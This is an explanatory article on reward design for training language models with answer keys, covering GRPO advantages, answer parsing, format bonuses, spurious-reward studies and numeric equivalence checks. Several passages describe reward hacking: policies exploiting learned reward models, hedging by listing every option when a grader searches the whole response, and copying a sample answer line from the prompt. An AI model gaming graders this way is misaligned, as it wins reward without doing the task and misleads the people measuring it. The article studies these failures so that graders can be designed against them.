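# Reward functions for training language models on benchmarks with ground-truth answers

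## How does an answer key become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with known answers. The model writes an answer, and a program compares it with the stored one and produces a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to increase this reward. The method suits mathematics problems with a numeric result, multiple-choice examinations and reading-comprehension tests, because comparing an answer with a key takes very little computation.

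The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a question. The answer key is the stored reference answer. The grader, which papers often call a verifier, is the program (sometimes a second model) that compares the answer in a response with the key and returns the reward. In the simplest case the reward is binary, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) writes this as R(y, y\*) = **1**[y ≡ y\*], where y is the model's answer, y\* is the key, and ≡ allows harmless differences in formatting.

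Before RLVR, developers mostly took their rewards from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced that network with an answer check and gave the method its name. It credited earlier work that had used answer matching to improve mathematical skill. The first gains were modest on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% and the 70-billion-parameter model's stayed at 93.5%.

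*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) popular. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples, and trained it with rule-based rewards. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. Such exploitation is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task better. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that RLVR underpinned most open reasoning models by 2026.

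### One problem, eight responses

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that RLVR researchers still use constantly. In one of its training problems, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The task is to find how many she sells altogether, and the answer in the key is 72.

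The trainer draws this question and the policy answers it eight times. The policy picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to its own probabilities, so the eight responses differ. Suppose two reach 72. Three work out May's sales, 24, and stop there. Two overlook the word "half" and add 48 to 48, giving 96. One doubles instead of halving and gets 144. The grader returns 1 for the two responses ending in 72 and 0 for the other six, including the three that stopped at 24, a correct intermediate result.

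These eight responses form a group. The trainer compares each response's reward with the group's mean and adjusts the model's parameters to make responses above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. Then it draws the next question. Real runs process many questions in each training step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures above, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question.

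The adjustment applies to the whole response. The three responses that stopped at 24 divided 48 by 2 correctly, but the update still makes that step less probable. A response that reaches 72 through faulty reasoning gets the same upward adjustment as one with a sound derivation. This is crude for a single group, but over many questions and samples the errors should mostly average out, because sound steps appear more often in responses that end correctly.

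### Numbers, options and missing information

The answer to the clip problem is an exact number, which the policy must produce without options to choose from. A multiple-choice version would list (A) 24, (B) 72, (C) 96 and (D) 144, with B as the key. The wrong options are called distractors, and good ones, like these, are answers that natural mistakes produce.

The remaining kind of question comes with an ambiguous context, a passage that does not contain enough information to answer it. If the problem said only that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and some more in May, no total would be correct. The best-known benchmark of this kind is *BBQ* (2021), whose 58,492 examples test whether models fall back on social stereotypes when a passage leaves the answer open. In an invented item in the same style, a grandmother and her grandson were at the library, and the model must choose who had trouble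 with the computer from the options "the grandmother", "the grandson" and "cannot be determined". *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which covers a Filipino version of the test, explains that the "unknown" option is always correct when the context is ambiguous. A companion item adds a sentence or two that settles the answer, such as that the grandson kept asking a librarian how to log in, and the key changes to "the grandson".

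Graders make mistakes on all of these. A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects. If the correct answer is 72, for example, a program that accepts only digits will reject "seventy-two". A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, as when a program searches the text for "72" and finds it in a response whose final answer is 96. A model's response may also include a confidence level. Calibration is how closely these confidence levels match the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

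### The advantage formula

The comparison with the group has an exact form. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), normally trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's mean reward as the expectation. (The rewards in that first paper came from a learned reward model; pairing GRPO with a rule-based check came later.) For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

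A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of the response gets this same number. The update multiplies it by the gradient of the token's log-probability, that is, by the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. A positive advantage moves the model along that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. GRPO also clips each update, so that one batch cannot change a token's probability too far, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

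For the eight responses to the clip problem:

- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
- Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong response has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do: two responses at +1.73 balance six at −0.58. (Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, returns +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

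### Why a penalty for wrong answers can do nothing

Many training recipes give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer. When rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, this does not discourage guessing any more than 0 does, because the advantages stay the same. For the same eight responses, the mean becomes (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation becomes 0.866. A correct response still has an advantage of (1 + 0.5)/0.866 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one still has (−1 + 0.5)/0.866 ≈ −0.58.

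Switching from rewards of 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 means doubling every reward and subtracting one. The subtraction lowers each reward and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. The doubling also doubles the standard deviation, so it cancels in the division. Any two reward levels can be converted into any other two by scaling and shifting, provided the correct answer keeps the higher one. Rewards of +1 for right and −100 for wrong would therefore produce the same advantages.

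Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the two advantages for 1/0 rewards from counts. With k correct responses out of G, their expressions simplify to √((G − k)/k) for a correct response and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong one, neither of which includes the reward levels.

So with two reward levels and this normalisation, giving wrong answers a negative reward instead of zero does not change training. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses +1 and −1, while *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses 1 and 0. This difference is not evidence of different attitudes towards errors. The equivalence depends on the algorithm. *Tulu 3* trained with PPO, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the size of the reward determined how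 much drift a correct answer could offset.

A penalty for wrong answers starts to matter when there is a third outcome, for example when a correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Shifting and rescaling cannot turn these rewards into 1, 0 and 0. The normalisation preserves only the position of the middle reward between the other two, which here is exactly halfway. Choosing three rewards therefore amounts to choosing one number, and that number has no effect in any group where only two of the three outcomes occur.

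### Leaving out the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing by the standard deviation distorts training. Its variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division and uses r_i − mean. In the clip example, a correct response gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. With rewards of +1 and −1, these become +1.5 and −0.5, so the reward scale no longer cancels. But because both numbers double, the effect is a larger step in the same direction, which gives the policy no new incentive to be careful.

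Subtracting the mean is much less contentious than the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, shows that Dr. GRPO's advantage is a constant multiple of the advantage in an older method, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of all the others.

The division changes how much weight each question gets. The table shows these weights for groups of eight with rewards of 1 and 0. Its last two columns use Bay and Yearick's result that the net update on a question equals the contrast between correct and wrong responses, multiplied by the standard deviation under GRPO and by its square under Dr. GRPO.

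| Correct out of 8 | GRPO advantage (correct / wrong) | Dr. GRPO advantage (correct / wrong) | Multiplier, GRPO | Multiplier, Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

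Under both rules, an evenly split group changes the model most. But going from four correct answers to one cuts GRPO's multiplier by a third and Dr. GRPO's by more than half, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias. Whether it is a fault depends on the aim. On average, Dr. GRPO optimizes the plain success rate, counting a gain of one percentage point equally on every question. As groups grow large, GRPO counts that gain more than twice as heavily on a question the policy solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick simulated both rules, and GRPO brought the hardest quarter of questions to a solve rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Each simulated policy was a single adjustable number per question, so the result illustrates the formula but provides little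 evidence about language models.

With a real model, the effect on accuracy looks small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, against 0.526 for a single standard GRPO run, and these gaps are about as large as the variation between seeds. The benefit for response length is clearer. Standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, and the policy can drift towards long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO drops that division too, and wrong answers became substantially shorter in the original experiments.

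### Groups in which every reward is the same

The last row of the table is a problem in practice. If all eight responses to the clip problem say 72, the mean reward is 1, every difference from it is 0, and the model does not change. The same happens if all eight are wrong, however large the penalty, because the group contains no better response to compare them with. In both cases GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator. Another reward, such as a small credit for a readable format, can break the tie, but then the group trains the policy on formatting alone.

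If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G responses is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, that is about 10% for a policy that solves the clip problem a quarter of the time, and 66% for one that solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which researchers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, succeeded in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no update. The figure falls to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64.

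*DAPO* deals with this through "dynamic sampling", which discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. It keeps GRPO's advantage formula, including the standard deviation. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 42 to 50 when the developers added dynamic sampling, the largest gain of their five changes. They added it last, so we can't tell from this gain what dynamic sampling would achieve without the other four.

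The filter requires more sampling. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, had to generate up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because the waiting time usually depends on a few very long responses, and reports reaching the same performance sooner with the filter on. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. That measurement may be sound, but the paper's explanation, that filtering can remove a question's correct responses and leave the inferior ones, does not fit *DAPO*'s published rule, which keeps or discards whole groups.

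A more basic objection, raised in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that the filter mostly removes hard questions, since they are the most likely to produce eight failures, and so training concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes sampling more responses to the hard questions instead. Bay and Yearick calculate that recovering 95% of the update from an unlimited group takes 11 responses for a question the policy solves half the time and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the Big-Math problems, and for some of those it may never produce a correct response for a binary reward to reinforce.

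## How does the grader find the answer, and what should an unreadable one earn?

Before a grader can compare an answer with the key, it has to find the answer in a response that may contain pages of working. Most prompts therefore specify a delimiter, a fixed marker that shows where the final answer is. Common choices are a pair of answer tags, the word "Answer:" on the last line, and \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around a result. If the grader can extract no admissible answer, the response counts as invalid, and the designer has to decide what reward it earns.

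### From a page of working to one string

Suppose the prompt for the clip problem tells the policy to box its final answer. A typical grader then works like this:

1. If the model writes a marker between its reasoning and its reply, the grader discards everything before the marker.
2. It searches the remaining text for the delimiter and takes whatever is inside.
3. If it finds no delimiter, it tries looser patterns, such as the words "the answer is" or the last number in the text.
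4. It checks that the string is admissible, meaning a number for a numeric question or one of the listed letters for a multiple-choice question.

The grader extracts an answer string from the response, then compares it with the key. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, do this for multiple-choice questions about short videos. Their parser looks first for a delimited answer block, then for wording that marks an answer or an option, then for a single-letter response. It accepts only letters that the question offers. It also guards against responses that repeat the instructions. Otherwise, if the prompt contained the sample line "Answer: B", a policy could score on some questions by copying it.

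Each fallback accepts some correct answers that the grader would otherwise miss, but also some wrong ones. If the correct answer is 72 and there is no fallback, "She sold 72 clips" earns nothing when the policy omits the box, which is a false negative. A fallback that takes the last number would fix this, but it would also accept "She sold 96 clips, more than the 72 she had planned", which is a false positive.

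A tolerant parser also weakens the incentive to use the delimiter at all. In one experiment, Sadhu and Cooper trained Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for the answer alone. On new questions of the same type, the parser could read every response, but only 0.44% of the responses strictly followed the answer format. A copy of the model trained to imitate reference answers followed it every time. Loose formatting doesn't lower scores as long as the same parser is used, but it can lower them a lot on other types of questions.

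### Missing, repeated and inadmissible answers

Some responses contain no box, and others contain several. The grader can take the first box, take the last box, or reject any response that does not contain exactly one. The table shows how each rule, with no fallback, grades responses to the clip problem, whose answer key is 72.

| Response | First match | Last match | Reject unless exactly one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
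| Ends "She sold 72 clips", with no box | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Boxes 24 as May's sales, then boxes 72 as the total | 24, wrong | 72, correct | invalid |
| Boxes 72, then adds "since half of 48 is 24" | 72, correct | 72, correct | 72, correct |
| Boxes 72, then boxes 96 as an alternative | 72, correct | 96, wrong | invalid |
| Writes "72 or 96" in a single box | invalid | invalid | invalid |
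| Boxes E when the options are A to D | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Taking the first match penalizes a model that boxes an intermediate result or corrects itself. The designer usually wants the last match, since that is the answer the model settled on. But if the model keeps writing after it has finished, invents a second problem and boxes that answer too, the grader marks the wrong problem. Rejecting responses with multiple matches avoids both mistakes but discards responses like the one in the second row, where the final answer would be clear to a human reader.

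Text after the answer does no harm as long as the grader finds the box, but a grader that takes the last number in the text would extract 24 from the third row. The result for "72 or 96" also depends on the program. A strict check rejects the string because it is not a number, but a program that takes the first number in the box accepts it as 72.

Naming two answers does not pay under any of the three rules. First-match and last-match graders look at only one position, so the policy can do no better than put its best guess there. Hedging pays only when the grader searches the whole response for the key. A policy that listed all four options would then score 100% on every multiple-choice question, against 25% for guessing. (A response that names two options because the question itself is undecidable raises a different problem.)

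A response can also give the right answer in the wrong form, such as "72" when the key is the letter B. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Indian entrance examinations with a grader that first tries to match the option's label. If that fails but the response contains the text of the correct option, it gets half credit, an accuracy reward of 0.5. Such a response therefore earns more than a wrong answer, but the policy still has an incentive to write the letter.

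### Adding or multiplying the format reward

*DeepSeek-R1* popularised two rule-based rewards, an accuracy reward based on the final answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Later recipes keep both but combine them in different ways. *VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains small models to differentiate functions, gives 1.0 for a correct derivative and adds 0.1 if the response boxes its answer. The older recipes in Sadhu and Cooper's study add 0.2 for format. *Spatial-Interactor* (2026), a method for training models on spatial questions about video, combines a task reward with a format reward, then standardises the result within the group.

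These rewards mainly distinguish between a correct answer, a readable wrong answer and an unreadable one. Under GRPO's normalisation, only the position of the readable wrong answer's reward relative to the other two matters. The last column of the table gives that position on a scale where an unreadable answer is 0 and a correct one is 1.

| Rule | Correct and readable | Wrong but readable | Unreadable | Position of a readable wrong answer |
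| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy plus 0.1 (Qasim and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy plus 0.2 (Sadhu and Cooper, older recipes) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy times format (Rastogi and colleagues) | up to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 0.1 bonus and a 0.9/0.1 weighting are therefore almost the same reward. A 0.1 penalty for unreadable answers is equivalent to the 0.1 bonus, because every reward is 0.1 lower than it would be with the bonus.

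The choice between adding and multiplying matters most for a correct answer in the wrong format. If a fallback finds the answer, adding still gives a reward of 1.0, without the small bonus, while multiplying gives 0. Rastogi and colleagues multiply because they want good explanations as well as correct answers. In early experiments with the accuracy reward alone, their model often stopped as soon as it had the answer, which doesn't help a student much.

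The format score is zero if the marker between reasoning and reply is missing. Otherwise it depends on the reply's length and its share of the output. For example, a 400-character reply in a 2,000-character output gets 0.8 for length and 0.67 for making up 20% of the output. These are multiplied, so a correct answer earns about 0.53. A wrong answer earns zero whatever its format score.

When correctness and format scores are multiplied, the policy can learn the format only from correct answers. This fits how Rastogi and colleagues train for the first 300 steps, using easy questions that the base model had solved in all four attempts. The policy would learn almost nothing from such questions with a plain binary reward, because nearly all the responses would earn the same score. The product gives different rewards to correct responses that differ in format, so the group still produces an update,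 which concerns only format.

### A group with no correct answer

A small format bonus can have a large effect when every response in the group is wrong. For example, all eight responses to a hard question might be wrong, with four earning a 0.1 bonus for boxing their answers and the other four earning none.

- The rewards are 0.1 four times and 0 four times, so the mean is 0.05.
- Every reward lies 0.05 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.05.
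- Each readable response has an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05)/0.05 = +1.
- Each unreadable response has an advantage of (0 − 0.05)/0.05 = −1.

These are the same advantages the group would have had if four responses had been correct and four wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the bonus. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same result as 0.1. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages would be +0.05 and −0.05, and the bonus would keep the small weight its designer gave it.

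Without the bonus, this group would teach the policy nothing, not even to box its answer.

Suppose instead that one response is correct and boxed, three are wrong and boxed, and four are unreadable. The rewards are 1.1, 0.1 three times and 0 four times. The correct response has an advantage of about +2.62, the readable wrong ones −0.21 and the unreadable ones −0.50. Training therefore discourages the readable wrong answers, though less than the unreadable ones. The bonus dominates only in groups without a correct answer, which are common for hard questions.

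This can be useful at the start of training. A policy that rarely boxes its answers gets almost no accuracy reward, even on questions it can solve, and the bonus trains it to put answers where the grader can find them. Once all eight responses are readable, they tie again and the format signal disappears. But the update also reinforces the faulty reasoning in the four readable failures. And if most of the unreadable responses were cut off before they finished, the bonus trains the policy to stop reasoning too early.

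Giving unreadable answers zero reward, without a separate format bonus, also teaches the model to format its answers whenever the group contains a readable success. Suppose four responses to the clip problem reach 72, but two of them omit the box and the grader has no fallback. The two boxed answers get an advantage of +1.73, while the two unboxed ones get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. A format bonus therefore adds little for a policy that already formats most of its answers and sometimes gets them right.

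### Training without correct answers

If the grader has trouble reading a policy's answers at the start of training, the policy's measured accuracy can rise without any improvement in its mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gain from training remains when the reward contains little or no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO, changing only the reward. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

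| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain after 300 steps, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

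Shao and colleagues obtained plausible wrong labels by taking the majority answers and keeping only the questions on which the majority was wrong. They offer two reasons why such labels might help. First, many wrong labels are close to the correct value, so mostly sound reasoning still earns the reward. Second, a response can match a label only if the grader can extract an answer from it. Any reward based on labels, right or wrong, is therefore partly a format reward. The random reward is not, because it rewards unreadable answers as often as readable ones.

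The results depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, whose effect was less reliable, especially for small models. The OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI stayed roughly flat with the random, format and incorrect-label rewards and improved clearly only with ground truth. Llama models gained little from the same three rewards or got worse.

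The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.3 points with the format reward, 10.2 with random rewards, and 15.3 with ground-truth rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data cutoff, the weaker rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and ground truth had a clear advantage.

### A change of habit

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and only predicted its output. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. Training with the weaker rewards raised the share of responses with code to around 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it.

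They then tested the explanation by changing the habit directly. When they made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose 15.0 points, from 49.4% to 64.4%, slightly more than it rose in 300 training steps with the format reward. When they gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the gain from that reward disappeared, so it had not come mainly from the model learning to box its answers. However, the incorrect-label reward kept its full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so Python use cannot explain all of the gains.

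The same habit made a format reward harmful for a weaker model. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2 trained on worked examples, wrote code in 98% of its responses, and its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% without. Its accuracy fell under the format reward, but rose 8.9 points when Shao and colleagues withheld that reward from responses containing Python. A reward that checks only for a box can evidently leave a bad method in place or make it worse. The format-reward run had no accuracy reward, so it is weak evidence against adding a small format bonus to an accuracy reward.

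Ground-truth training also raised the use of code at first, but code use later fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The model seems to have learned more than a change of style.

### Why random rewards can change a model

Random rewards should not favour any particular kind of response on average. Even when most of the model's answers are correct, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises correct responses as often as it rewards them. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits each GRPO update. GRPO computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and stops pushing the probability further once that ratio leaves a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2.

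For likely tokens, this limit only restricts decreases in probability. If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, clipping stops a downward push at 0.72, but the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Over many random updates, the policy drifts towards whatever it was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included code, which happened to work well.

When the researchers disabled clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps, which supports this account. Individual runs without clipping were unstable, and some improved or deteriorated by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues propose the clipping bias as the explanation and caution that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

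Other researchers dispute this. Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations in their survey. One is that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and the strength of the model matters instead, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The other is contamination, where the model saw the test questions during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

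Contamination alone doesn't explain why a model that had already memorised the answers would score so poorly before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate a shortcut, so that the model recalls answers it previously tried to work out. Shao and colleagues have some evidence against pure recall. Their model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, although it stopped using code when they rewrote the story around the numbers.

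*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation parts of the MATH dataset are so similar. The paper still favours an algorithmic explanation, in which clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses).

Contamination explains the contrast between the two AIME years well, but it cannot explain all gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that had random tokens in place of the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. The result was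 sharply different when the prompts contained only random tokens.

This training contained no problems to memorise and no information about correctness, but it could reinforce a way of responding, such as writing out steps and putting the answer where the instruction asks for it. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The result also suggests one reason why Shao and colleagues saw so little improvement outside the Qwen family. They gave Qwen2.5-Math its official prompt, which asks for a boxed answer, and gave the other models no such instruction.

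### Measuring the untrained model fairly

If training mainly teaches a model to suit the test's format, a better test of the untrained model should shrink the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing the scores they reported before training with the same models' official scores or with standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation.

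The likely causes include poor answer extraction, the wrong prompt format, unsuitable sampling settings and too short a limit on response length. Some official scores came from prompts that contained worked examples, which gives the untrained model an advantage. Chandak and colleagues accept that this comparison is not entirely fair, but they argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few examples in the prompt do.

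We can roughly correct Shao and colleagues' results by measuring gains from the 64.4% that the untrained model reached with the Python sentence in its prompt. The ground-truth gain then shrinks from 29.1 points to about 14, and the random-reward gain from 21.4 to about 6. The format-only model reached 71.4% after 150 steps but ended at about 63%, slightly below this baseline. Changing the prompt without any training therefore gives about half of the original ground-truth gain. The correction changes the sizes of the gains more than the ranking of the rewards.

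Sadhu and Cooper measured readability more directly. They compared their answer-only GRPO training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates reference answers. On two sets of questions about real videos, which neither model had trained on, the GRPO model scored 7.9 and 4.1 points lower. The parser could read 89.7% and 94.8% of its answers, compared with 99.9% and 100% of the supervised model's. On questions where both models gave readable answers, the differences were +0.8 and −0.6 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

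That comparison is imperfect because questions that produce unreadable answers may also be the hardest, but it suggests that most of the deficit came from formatting. Formatting cannot explain the 3.9-point deficit on questions like those in training, because the parser could read every answer to them.

A starting score below chance is another warning sign. In Sadhu and Cooper's older experiments, Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 7.6% of 105 four-option questions correctly before training, when random guessing would give 25%. Unreadable answers are a likely cause, although a strong preference for wrong options could have the same effect. Training with the answer reward and the 0.2 format bonus raised the score to 30.5%, but always answering C would have scored 31.4%. Sadhu and Cooper did not record how many answers the parser could read, so we can't tell how much of the 22.9-point gain came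 from better formatting and how much from better understanding. They recommend that researchers publish the share of readable answers and the accuracy among them next to the overall score.

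## When do two numeric answers count as the same?

After extracting an answer, the grader has to check whether it equals the key. This is easy for the clip problem, where nearly every correct response ends in "72". Suppose instead that a question asks for the length, in metres, of each half of a one-metre rope. The key is 1/2, but a policy might write 0.5, 0.50 m or \frac{2}{4}, the LaTeX code for two quarters.

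### The usual cascade

Graders usually handle this with a cascade, a series of comparisons that starts with the cheapest and stops at the first match:

1. **Clean both strings.** The program removes spaces, currency signs, units and purely visual LaTeX commands, and writes fractions and roots in a standard form.
2. **Compare the text.** Identical strings match.
3. **Compare the numbers.** If both strings represent numbers, they match when the difference is within a tolerance.
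4. **Compare symbolically.** An algebra library subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the result, which is zero if they are equal. Math-Verify, an open-source grading library from Hugging Face, combines this kind of comparison with LaTeX parsing.
5. **Ask a model.** A language model reads the key and the answer, usually with the question, and returns a verdict.

*Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training models with verified solutions, uses the first four steps for competition problems. It cleans the strings under two sets of conventions and accepts a match under either. The numeric tolerance is 10⁻⁶, and the symbolic check stops after five seconds because some model outputs are extremely slow to simplify.

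The table follows five answers through the cascade when the key is 1/2.

| Answer | After cleaning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Accepted as text |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Accepted as a number if the program can evaluate 1/2, otherwise symbolically |
| 50% | 50, if the program deletes the percent sign | Rejected by steps 2 to 4; only a model could accept it |
| 0.50 m | 0.50, if the program deletes the unit | Accepted as a number, or symbolically |
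| \frac{2}{4} | 2/4 | Accepted as a number if the program can evaluate fractions, otherwise symbolically |

If the cleaning step replaces the percent sign with division by 100, 50% becomes 0.5 and matches a reference answer of 0.5. If it doesn't remove units, "0.50 m" is not a plain number, and the algebra library may treat m as an unknown and reject the answer.

Whether two numeric answers count as the same also depends on the question. "50%" would be correct if the question asked what share of the rope each piece contains, but not if it asked for each piece's length in metres. The first four steps don't use the question, so they give the same result in both cases.

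A model grader can take the question into account, but its verdict depends on its instructions. The grading prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats 1/2 as equal to both 0.5 and 2/4, but is strict about signs. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) tells its grader to ignore units, so "16km" matches a key of 16. A model that followed this literally would accept "0.50 km" when the correct answer is 0.50 m.

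Real programs can also fail on answers that the cascade should accept. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a cascade of text, numeric and symbolic comparison on 2,062 unreduced fractions, and it crashed on all of them.

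### Absolute and relative tolerance

The numeric step has to allow some difference because people round their answers and computers store most decimals only approximately. An absolute tolerance ε accepts an answer a for a key k if |a − k| ≤ ε. A relative tolerance grows with the size of the key and accepts a if |a − k| ≤ ε|k|. Another option is to round both numbers before comparing them. *CoSineVerifier*'s prompt allows rounding to two decimal places.

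| Key | Answer | Absolute, 10⁻⁶ | Relative, 10⁻⁴ | Both rounded to two decimals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 6.46 | 84/13 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| 0.0000002 | 0.0000005 | accepted | rejected | accepted |

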